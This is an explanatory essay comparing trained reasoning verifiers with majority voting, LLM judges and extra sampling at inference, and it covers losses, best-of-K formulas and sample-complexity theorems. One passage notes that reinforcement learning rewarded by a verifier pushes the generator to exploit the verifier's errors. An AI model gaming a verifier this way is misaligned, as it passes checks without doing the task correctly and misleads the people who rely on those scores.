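# Can extra sampling at inference replace training reasoning verifiers on wrong solutions?

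## How reasoning verifiers are trained and used

A reasoning verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Language models often fail a multi-step problem on one attempt and solve it on another, so developers have a generator model write several candidate solutions and a verifier pick the one to submit. The verifier works without a reference answer because none is available in real use.

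*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, presents the standard method for training verifiers and GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems. The verifier is trained on both correct and wrong solutions. Collecting the wrong ones takes no extra sampling, since a generator that is right 30% of the time produces more than two wrong solutions for every correct one. A developer can label the wrong solutions and train on them as negative examples, or discard them, which is positive-only training. The question is whether a system trained without them can compensate by drawing more samples at inference.

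### One word problem from start to finish

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the recipe, includes a GSM8K problem with two candidate solutions. Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school, walks back home, and then goes to the market, covering 140 metres in total. How far is the market from the house? One solution counts the school trip both ways, subtracts 100 from 140 and answers 40. The other subtracts only 50 and answers 90. Both read smoothly, and the second is wrong only because it leaves out the walk home.

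A script compares each final answer with the reference answer, 40, and labels the first candidate correct and the second wrong. Because the script doesn't check the reasoning, the labels are easy to produce but slightly unreliable. A candidate that reaches 40 through bad arithmetic is also labeled correct, a flaw Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged. For programming problems, test cases replace the reference answer.

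Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two passes over the training problems, because its samples became less varied after that. They then drew 100 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems, labelled all 750,000, and trained a separate verifier on them for one pass. At test time, the generator writes 100 solutions to each new problem, the verifier scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. V-STaR adds a loop that retrains the generator on its correct solutions, samples again, and adds the new solutions, right and wrong, to the verifier's training data. The later mistakes come from a better generator and are harder to spot.

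### The training losses, and where the wrong solutions enter

Most verifiers are classifiers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes binary classification of correct against incorrect reasoning as the typical set-up. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution y and outputs a score r(x, y) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write the loss as two averages, one over correct solutions y⁺ and one over wrong solutions y⁻:

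L = − E[ log r(x, y⁺) ] − E[ log(1 − r(x, y⁻)) ]

The second term is the negative term. If the verifier gives Andy's 90-metre solution a score of 0.9, this term adds −log(0.1), about 2.3, to the loss. At a score of 0.1, it adds only about 0.1. Training therefore pushes that solution's score down.

Without the negative term, a verifier can bring the loss to zero by giving every solution a score of 1, which makes it useless for choosing among them. Training the same classifier on correct solutions alone therefore doesn't work. A positive-only system has to choose among candidates by other means, such as a vote over their answers, the probability that a model trained on correct solutions assigns to each candidate, or an evaluation by a language model not trained as a verifier.

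The form of the classification loss seems to matter little. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and reported that switching to the logarithmic loss made a negligible difference. The newer *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) keeps the same design. It samples 16 candidate solutions for each question in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, labels them against the reference answers, and fits a small classifier on top of the generator. Labels can also apply to each reasoning step instead of the whole solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that step labels helped classifier verifiers in mathematics but gave no advantage across 14 subject areas.

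A different loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), works on pairs. Hosseini and colleagues matched correct solutions with wrong solutions to the same problem and minimised

L = − E[ log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ) ], with s(x, y) = β log( V(y|x) / G(y|x) )

Here V(y|x) is the probability the verifier assigns to the solution text, G(y|x) is the probability under the frozen starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far V can move from G. The loss falls as the ratio V/G for the correct solution rises relative to the ratio for the wrong one. A problem with ten correct samples and six wrong ones gives up to 60 pairs, but a problem with no wrong samples gives none, so DPO cannot run on correct samples alone either. At test time the system ranks candidates by V(y|x).

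Zhang and colleagues instead turned verification into ordinary text prediction. They append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and solution, and train the model to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. This method needs wrong solutions too, because a model trained only on "Yes" learns to always write "Yes". The score is the probability of "Yes". In a longer variant, the model writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. The prompt format is still in use; the verifier in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) must reply with exactly one word, Yes or No.

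Reinforcement learning can replace text prediction in this last step. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model judge its own solutions and reward it when its judgement matches the label. They put equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in every batch because most samples are wrong early in training and most are right later.

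An LLM judge is a language model that receives the same question in its prompt but has had no verifier training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 off-the-shelf models in this role.

Two rates describe the accuracy of a verifier that accepts or rejects candidate solutions. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. If 30 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 accepts 27 correct candidates and 14 wrong ones, so about two thirds of what it accepts is correct. On a harder problem where only 10 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier with the same rates accepts 9 correct candidates and 18 wrong ones, so only one third of what it accepts is correct. A verifier with good rates can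 therefore do badly on hard problems, where extra sampling is supposed to help.

### Coverage, best-of-K and majority voting

Coverage, also written pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K candidates is correct. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This formula applies to a single problem, and using it with the average p across problems can greatly overestimate coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, its coverage at ten attempts would be 96%. Coverage based on the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

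Coverage says nothing about which candidate the system submits. Best-of-K does: draw K candidates, submit the one with the highest verifier score, and count how often it is correct. The obvious way to measure this is to repeat the draw many times and average, which is slow and noisy. Hosseini and colleagues give an exact shortcut. Draw a larger pool of N candidates once, sort them by verifier score from high to low, and write αᵢ = 1 if the candidate at position i is correct and 0 if not, counting positions from zero. Then

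Best-of-K = [ Σ C(N − i − 1, K − 1) · αᵢ ] / C(N, K), summing i from 0 to N − K

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The logic is short. Candidate i wins a draw of K exactly when the draw contains it and takes its other K − 1 members from the N − i − 1 candidates ranked below it. The formula counts those draws for every correct candidate and divides by the number of all draws. It assumes that no two candidates have the same score.

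In an example with N = 4 and K = 2, the candidates have correctness 1, 0, 1, 0 from highest score to lowest. The first is correct and outranks three others, so it contributes 3. The second is wrong and contributes 0. The third is correct and outranks only the fourth, so it contributes 1. There are six possible pairs, so best-of-2 accuracy is 4/6.

The same four candidates give a coverage figure to set beside it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard estimator, which for one problem with c correct candidates among N is 1 − C(N − c, K) / C(N, K). With two correct among four, only one pair in six contains no correct candidate, so pass@2 is 5/6. A random pick would be right half the time. The order of the scores decides where a verifier lands:

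| Correctness in score order | Best-of-2 | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (perfect ranking) | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (worst ranking) | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Iyengar splits success the same way, into the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the system selects it if it exists. In the middle row, the probability of success is 5/6 times 4/5. More samples raise the first factor. They may also lower the second, depending on the selector, and most of the disagreement about sampling and training is about whether they do.

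Majority voting selects an answer without a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many solutions and submitting the most common final answer. This needs no labels, extra training or second model, which makes it the natural selector for a positive-only system. However, it requires final answers that a program can match, so it can't be applied directly to code or proofs. It also doesn't help at K = 2, where two different answers tie, and it fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which a farmer feeds each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, giving the flock 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the problem asks how much is left for the last meal. The right answer is 60 − 40 = 20 cups. The majority answer was 2,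 from dividing 40 by 20, while the trained verifier picked a solution that reached 20.

### What more inference compute can buy

"More compute at test time" covers several purchases. The plainest is more candidates, a larger K. A second is more verifier votes: run a verifier that writes out its reasoning several times on the same candidate and average the verdicts. The third is longer reasoning inside a single attempt, which changes p itself and leaves K at one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against adding these up as one scalar budget, because the methods fail in different ways, and they treat the number of candidates and the number of evaluator calls as separate axes. (They also describe search over half-finished solutions, a hybrid in which scores steer the writing.)

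Sampling many verification votes per solution takes a lot of compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measures the compute for S solutions with V verifications each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. With λ = 2, the value used for the paper's trained verifier, eight solutions with 32 votes each take as much compute as 520 solutions with no votes. A comparison at equal K would leave out the compute used for the votes. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the dollar cost of every call, including selection and critique. A classifier verifier uses much less compute per candidate, since it reads the solution and outputs a number without generating text.

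### Two uses for a wrong solution

Wrong solutions can train the generator as well as the verifier. V-STaR trains the verifier on both correct and wrong solutions but the generator only on correct ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, now common for reasoning models, trains the generator on both. In the version Chen and colleagues use, the generator writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each solution according to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two correct solutions in a group of eight, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) only lowers the probability of wrong solutions, for settings where a failed check is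 trustworthy evidence but a passed one is not.

The phrase "trained without negative examples" is hard to apply to an off-the-shelf reasoning model used as a judge. The model has probably already learned from many wrong solutions while being trained as a generator, though it hasn't been trained to label them. A fair comparison therefore keeps the generator fixed and varies only the selector's training data.

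### The question, stated exactly

For a fixed generator and set of problems, let A₊(K) be the accuracy of best-of-K with a verifier trained on correct and wrong solutions. Let A₋(K) be the accuracy with a selector that has not been trained on wrong solutions, whether it is a majority vote, a score learned from correct solutions only, or an LLM judge. If the trained verifier has a budget of K₀ samples, does A₋(K) reach A₊(K₀) for any K, and if so, what is the smallest such K?

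K counts only candidates, so a full answer also has to include the compute each approach uses for votes and longer reasoning. A developer trains the verifier once but has to draw extra samples for every problem. Raising K to ten times K₀ might therefore be worthwhile for a system that answers a thousand questions but not for one that answers a billion.

One view is that more sampling is enough, because a capable generator eventually produces the right answer and a vote or an untrained judge can find it. On this view, training on wrong solutions only saves some compute. A second view is that sampling cannot replace this training, because a selector that never learned to recognise a plausible mistake will keep choosing it however many candidates it is given. A third view is that extra samples can make up for missing negative examples, but only until the selector's own error rate stops the gains.

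## The view that more sampling is enough

The case for sampling begins with coverage, because a vote, a program or an untrained judge can select a correct solution only if the generator has produced one.

### Coverage keeps rising

The main evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested repeated sampling on five tasks: 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 mathematics problems from MiniF2F written in the proof language Lean, the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, and the real GitHub bug reports in SWE-bench Lite. Two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote 10,000 solutions to each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug.

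Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Some very weak models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

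Brown and colleagues fitted the growth with the formula

c ≈ exp(a·K^b)

where c is coverage and a and b are constants for each model and task, both negative when coverage rises towards 1. The 8B Llama's coverage on MATH was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. A curve through those two points has b ≈ −0.54, and the share of problems without a correct sample falls from 17% at K = 100 to about 5% at 1,000 and 1.6% at 10,000. The formula is only approximate, and it fits the same model's results on MiniF2F poorly.

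Coverage in mathematics may include lucky guesses, because only the final answer counts. The researchers read 105 of the 8B Llama's correct GSM8K samples and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. This is reassuring for that model on easy problems, but it is little evidence about Pythia-160M on MATH, where guessing probably explains much of the 57% coverage.

The same study also contains the best-known evidence against the view. While the 8B Llama's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, the largest improvement from any practical selector was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The selectors were a majority vote, an off-the-shelf reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. High coverage therefore cannot establish the sampling view by itself. But the result doesn't show that training on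 wrong solutions would have fixed the problem, because two of the selectors already used a trained model.

### Voting without labels

Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting in 2022, reasoning that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. For arithmetic problems, they put eight hand-written examples in the prompt and drew 40 samples per problem, without any training. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

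The trained verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, paired with a fine-tuned GPT-3, had scored 55%. The generators were different, so this comparison does not show that sampling beats training on negative examples. PaLM scored 56.5% with a single attempt and no voting, already above the GPT-3 system. Voting also helped a weak model much less, raising UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM scored 74.1%, practically the same as with a plain count, because it gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. In this test, then, a positive-only system gained practically nothing from using the generator's own probabilities in the vote.

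### When a program can check the answer

The case for more sampling is strongest when a program can check correctness. If the program accepts every correct candidate and no wrong one, best-of-K accuracy equals coverage, and no trained verifier can do better. There is then no need to train a selector on wrong solutions.

Lean comes close to this ideal, since its checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled complete proofs independently and ran each through Lean. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 48 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench with 32 samples, 59 with 64, and 93 with 2,048. Goedel-Prover-V2, a rival system that repairs its failed proofs instead of starting afresh, solved 86. Fresh sampling solved 88 with roughly equal decoding compute, by the researchers' estimate.

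Checking is also fast. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, reports a median time of under a second per proof. It also reports that in a comparison on 1,000 real requests, no naturally occurring proof passed the service's checker and failed a stricter one, although people can deliberately write such proofs.

However, the generator may still have learned from failures, because Leang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that gave failed proofs a reward of zero, though they saw only modest gains from that stage. Lean also can check a proof only against a formal statement. Most questions are written in ordinary language, and an error in translating them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. When Leang and colleagues built their training data, they translated formal statements back into English and discarded those that no longer matched the original problem.

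Unit tests are a weaker kind of checker. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests. A bigger difficulty is that a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it, so the model has to write one.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how well a model can use its own tests to select a correct patch. Before any further training, Qwen3-Coder-30B produced at least one correct patch in eight attempts for 46.7% of 270 held-out bugs. Selection with the model's own tests returned a correct patch for 33.5%, against 30.0% for a majority vote and 26.0% for a random pick. The median test contained no assertions, so it couldn't reject anything. Selection here relies on a model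 that hasn't been trained to judge patches, so it lacks the guarantee that makes Lean so useful.

### A model that checks its own candidates

For problems without an exact checker, the best evidence for the view comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). In that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each one 50 times, with no verifier training. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The system submitted the solution with the highest average score. If the top three scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

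| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Self-check of 200 | Coverage at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 1/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 | 11/15 |
| MATH | 426/500 | 460/500 | 467/500 | 495/500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104/200 | 118/200 | 135/200 | 164/200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63/140 | 75/140 | 97/140 | 137/140 |

Self-checking beat the vote on all four benchmarks and recovered between 20% and 57% of the gap between the vote and coverage. Raising the vote to 1,000 samples changed almost nothing. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. A vote fails here, but a checker can succeed, because its average verdict was 0.98 for the correct solution and 0.36 for the most common answer.

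Zhao and colleagues found that, among questions with at least one correct candidate, accuracy rose as they added samples, even though a larger pool contains more plausible mistakes that might confuse the checker. They call this implicit scaling. They attribute it to a larger pool being more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, and so easier to verify.

These are single runs, and the AIME set has only 15 questions. The full procedure was also expensive, at about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time, or $200 with a preliminary filter. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced the cost to $12, but much of the benefit disappeared, and on MATH the system scored 456, below the 460 of a simple vote. Most importantly, the study did not include a verifier trained on wrong solutions. It shows that an untrained checker can beat voting, but not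 that it can match a trained verifier on the same candidates.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) took the approach further with a newer model, applying it to the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote up to 5,000 programs for each part of a problem. The system grouped programs that behaved identically on generated test inputs. The same model, with no training as a judge, then compared representatives of the groups in a tournament. The score rose from 332 out of 600 with 50 programs to 447 with 5,000, enough for a gold medal. Ranking by majority vote gave 314, and random selection gave 300.

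This is an impressive result for an untrained judge, but selection was easier than in best-of-K because the contest allows 50 graded submissions per problem, so a correct program only had to rank near the top. Even so, the gap between the judge's results and those with unlimited submissions widened as the pool of programs grew.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) also relied on prompts alone. Its system writes a proof, lists the errors, revises the proof and repeats, accepting a proof only if it passes five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports checking without trained verifiers, but it is poor evidence for sampling. When the same models wrote 32 proofs and selected the best one themselves, they scored only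 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from revising proofs in response to criticism.

Some developers of the strongest proof-writing systems still train verifiers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists DeepSeekMath-V2 among the leading systems, and DeepSeekMath-V2's developers trained a verifier and a "meta-verifier" as well as the generator.

### Whether trained verifiers transfer

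Supporters of sampling also argue that negative examples go out of date. A verifier learns to recognize the mistakes of one generator, and the next generator makes different ones. The developer then has to collect and label new solutions, whereas a vote among sampled answers works with any generator.

There is good evidence that a verifier can become less accurate when the generator changes. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), a reward model that scored whole solutions did worse on a different generator from the one that had supplied its training data, although a model that scored individual steps still helped a stronger generator. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) found that a verifier trained on a base model's solutions had poor accuracy after reinforcement learning had changed that model. This is a harsher test than ordinary sampling,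 because the reinforcement learning used the verifier's scores as its reward and so encouraged the model to exploit the verifier's errors.

Changing the task can hurt a verifier more than changing the generator. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge individual steps taken by tool-using agents, many reward models trained for mathematics or web navigation struggled to exceed 55% accuracy. Commercial language models did best overall, but reward models trained specifically on tool use beat the open language models by a wide margin.

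The argument also depends on untrained judges coping better with a new generator, but the evidence is against this. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, prompted 15 models to judge one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its errors the judges caught. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a case in which the share of wrong solutions a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved.

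Mohsin and colleagues trained their coding model to write tests that catch wrong patches, then tried it on errors increasingly unlike those in training. The trained model rejected 91% of artificial errors of a familiar type and 74% of real mistakes by independent generators. Before training, the same model rejected 72% and 51%, so the trained model's lead grew slightly, from 19 points to 23. Poor transfer is therefore a reason to refresh a verifier's training data, but not to expect an untrained judge to do better.

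### What an untrained judge has already learned

How well a model can check its own solutions depends heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues asked other models to judge a set of hard cases from their experiments. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 22.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained extensively on reasoning problems, recognised 68.8%. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that models which solve more problems are generally better at judging solutions, although the link is weak on the easiest problems and irregular on the hardest.

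The recent successes all used strong reasoning models, such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, which probably learned a good deal about errors while being trained as generators. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) makes the related point that models now learn many of the most effective ways to use extra inference compute, such as longer reasoning, during training, whereas developers add voting afterwards.

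The 2025 results give strong support to the view that a developer with a good reasoning model can often select usefully among sampled solutions without building a verifier dataset. Outside domains with exact checkers, none of these experiments tests the stronger claim that sampling can replace learning from wrong solutions altogether, because none uses a capable judge known to have learned nothing from errors.

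## The view that wrong solutions teach what sampling cannot

Correct solutions share many features, but only some of those features make them correct. According to the second view, a verifier needs wrong solutions to learn which features matter. Sampling more candidates at inference doesn't help, because the new ones are unlabeled.

Suppose a learning algorithm has to choose between two rules. One accepts a solution if every step is valid, and the other accepts it if it is well laid out, with numbered steps and a clearly marked answer. If the algorithm trains only on correct solutions, and every correct solution is well laid out, both rules accept all the examples, and a million more correct solutions would not help it choose. The solution that puts Andy's market 90 metres from his house is well laid out but wrong, so including it with a label marking it as wrong would eliminate the layout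 rule.

Without that label, the learner may learn the layout rule. If 30% of a generator's candidates are correct and tidy, 50% are wrong and tidy, and 20% are wrong and messy, the rule removes only the messy 20%. A random pick from the rest is correct three times in eight, and sampling more candidates doesn't change that.

The wrong examples have to be convincing. If they are all messy, the verifier can separate them perfectly from the correct ones by layout alone, so training won't correct its reliance on layout.

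Instead of choosing between the two rules, a cautious learner could also accept a solution only if it passes both. In this toy case that works perfectly without any wrong examples. With a thousand candidate rules it is much harder, because many will be too strict, and each of those can make the learner reject good solutions until a correct example shows that the rule is too strict.

### How many examples a verifier needs

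In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) calculate how many examples each approach needs. They treat a solution as a problem followed by a list of steps. Given the problem and the steps so far, a verifier outputs YES if the latest step is legitimate and NO if it isn't. It accepts a solution if it outputs YES at every step. Otherwise, its first NO marks the first error. The learner starts with a list H of candidate verifiers, such as a thousand different prompts for an LLM judge, and they assume that one of these verifiers, h*, is perfect.

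In the first theorem, the training data are a random sample of correct and faulty solutions, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty one. The learner picks any verifier in H that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that verifier errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source, provided the number of examples is at least

m = (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

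The proof starts with a verifier that errs on more than a share ε of solutions. The probability that it labels all m random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such verifiers, so the probability that at least one of them labels every example correctly is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. A similar result holds for infinite classes of verifiers, with ln|H| replaced by a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce.

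The second theorem covers positive-only training. For each training problem, the learner receives one correct solution, drawn at random from possibly very many. The learned verifier must never accept a faulty solution, and on all but a share ε of problems it must accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct ones. The learner discards every candidate verifier that rejects a training example, then accepts a new solution only if all the remaining verifiers do, like the cautious learner in the toy case. Since h* accepts every correct solution, it is never discarded, and since it rejects every faulty solution, the learner does too. The learner can therefore err only by rejecting a correct solution, which happens when a remaining verifier is too strict.

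To bound these errors, take any group of verifiers from H and let q be the probability that at least one of them rejects a random correct solution. The whole group survives m examples with probability (1 − q)^m. The learner has to rule out every group with a large q, and H contains 2^|H| groups, compared with only |H| single verifiers in the first proof. The logarithm of 2^|H| is |H| ln 2, so the number of examples grows in proportion to |H| itself:

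m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

The factor η appears because a problem counts as a failure only if the verifier rejects more than a fraction η of its correct solutions. Keeping the overall rejection rate below ηε therefore keeps the fraction of failed problems below ε.

With |H| = 1000, ε = δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the first formula gives (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 198 examples. The second gives (693.1 + 3.0)/0.005, or about 139,000. A factor of ten in this gap comes from η, which the first theorem does not have. Both figures are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer examples.

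But for some lists of verifiers, the linear growth is unavoidable. Balcan and colleagues divide all solutions to one problem into |H| groups. Verifier i rejects group i and accepts everything else, and exactly one group, chosen at random, is faulty. Each correct example rules out only one group as the faulty one. With 1000 groups, at least 750 could still be faulty after 250 examples. A verifier that accepts half of all correct solutions has to accept some from at least 250 of these, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty solution. A single solution labelled as wrong would identify the faulty group.

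### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Comparing 198 with 139,000 overstates the value of the labels, because the second theorem also has a stricter requirement. Its verifier must never accept a faulty solution, while the verifier in the first theorem may accept some.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) show that this stricter goal can lead to many more mistakes. In their setting, the verifier judges one solution after another, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. A learner that starts with a list H of candidate verifiers and follows the majority of those still on it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With 1000 verifiers, that is at most nine mistakes. With the same feedback, a learner that may never accept a faulty solution can make up to 999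 mistakes on some lists of that size.

A learner can avoid most of these mistakes if it is allowed to wrongly accept even one faulty solution. By the bound in the same paper, with 1000 verifiers such a learner needs to make at most 44 mistakes in total, and one allowed two false acceptances needs to make at most 18. In the example that forces 999 mistakes, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total to one, because the learner can accept everything until the expert objects. But that objection is a negative label, which a positive-only learner never receives.

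Giving both learners the same goal isolates the effect of the labels. In the example with 1000 groups, the goal is a verifier that errs on at most 5% of candidates. Half of the generator's candidates are correct and spread evenly over the 999 good groups, and the other half come from the faulty group. With labels, the first wrong example identifies the faulty group, and five random examples include a wrong one 97% of the time. With only correct examples, the learner can't distinguish the faulty group from a good group it hasn't seen yet, so the best it can do is reject every unseen group. It then needs about 2,300 examples to see 90% of the good groups, which brings its error down to 5%. In this artificial case, the labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 400.

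The same case also supports sampling. Half of the unlabelled candidates would come from a group that never appears among the correct training solutions, which strongly suggests that something is wrong with that group. Research on learning from positive and unlabelled data, which Balcan and colleagues mention as a related field, uses this kind of evidence. Extra samples can therefore carry information about mistakes even without labels, but a system has to learn from the samples to use it, and best-of-K with a fixed selector only ranks them.

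Correct solutions are also enough in two other situations. In one, each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include all of them. The learner can then make its own negative examples, since any step that departs from every listed solution must be wrong. The smaller formula applies again and gives about 198 training problems, even though the verifier must reject every faulty solution on the problems it handles. This suggests that the strict goal alone doesn't cause the linear growth. The result is little help with ordinary word problems, whose correct solutions can be worded in countless ways.

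The other situation is when a solution is correct whenever all its steps belong to a permitted set. In a river-crossing puzzle, a learner can collect the moves that appear in correct solutions and accept only those moves. Here, requiring any two verifiers on the list to both accept a solution gives another verifier on the list, so the number of correct solutions needed grows with ln|H| instead of |H|. With the numbers above, about 2,000 would be enough. Many reasoning errors don't fit this pattern. Every operation in the 90-metre solution is legitimate, so a list of permitted operations cannot catch the missing walk home.

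### Detecting false statements from true ones

Another branch of theory concerns whether correct examples can be enough even when the supply is unlimited. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world. A detector receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and each one eventually appears. The detector can also check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list and whether a language model would produce it. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

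The set-up follows a model of language learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s. In Gold's model, a learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must work out which language on a list they come from. If its guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, it has identified the language "in the limit". Gold showed that this is impossible for many simple lists when the learner sees only sentences that belong to the language. Karbasi and colleagues prove that learning to detect falsehoods from true statements alone is possible for exactly the lists whose languages a learner can identify in the limit from such sentences.

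A small example shows why it can fail. Suppose a language model generates the claim that an arithmetic shortcut works for 1, then that it works for 2, and so on without end. In world 1 the shortcut works only for 1, in world 2 only for 1 and 2, and so on. In one more world it works for every number. In every world except that one, some of the model's claims are false.

Suppose we show the detector "it works for 1" over and over. Since this is the only true statement in world 1, the detector must at some point report a falsehood. We then add "it works for 2" and repeat both statements until the detector reports a falsehood again, then add 3, and so on. The complete sequence includes this statement for every number, so the model was right that the shortcut always works, but the detector has wrongly reported a falsehood infinitely many times.

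Giving the detector statements labelled false solves the problem. The detector accepts the model until one of the model's claims matches a statement labelled false. In world 5, this happens when the detector receives "it works for 6" labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the same strategy succeeds for every countable list of worlds.

Their proof that detection is as hard as identification also explains why correct examples can show that a rule is too strict but not that it is too lenient. True statements eliminate every world in which one of them is false, but not a world in which all of them are true and some falsehoods also count as true. Similarly, correct examples cannot rule out the layout rule, because it accepts everything the validity rule accepts and more.

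The theorem is less useful as a guide to training than this contrast suggests. The labelled sequence eventually contains every false statement, so the detector only has to look up the model's claims in a list. It never has to recognise a new mistake, which is a verifier's job. The theorem also doesn't establish how many labels the detector needs or what happens when some are wrong. The impossibility result requires infinitely many worlds. With finitely many, a learner that always guesses the narrowest world consistent with the examples will eventually be right.

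The problem remains hard even when the examples arrive at random instead of in a hostile order. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) discuss Dana Angluin's 1988 result that if a list of languages is unidentifiable in Gold's model, every learner given random examples still has at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on the right language. They strengthen the result by showing that, with the same probability, the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

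### Writing solutions is easier to learn than judging them

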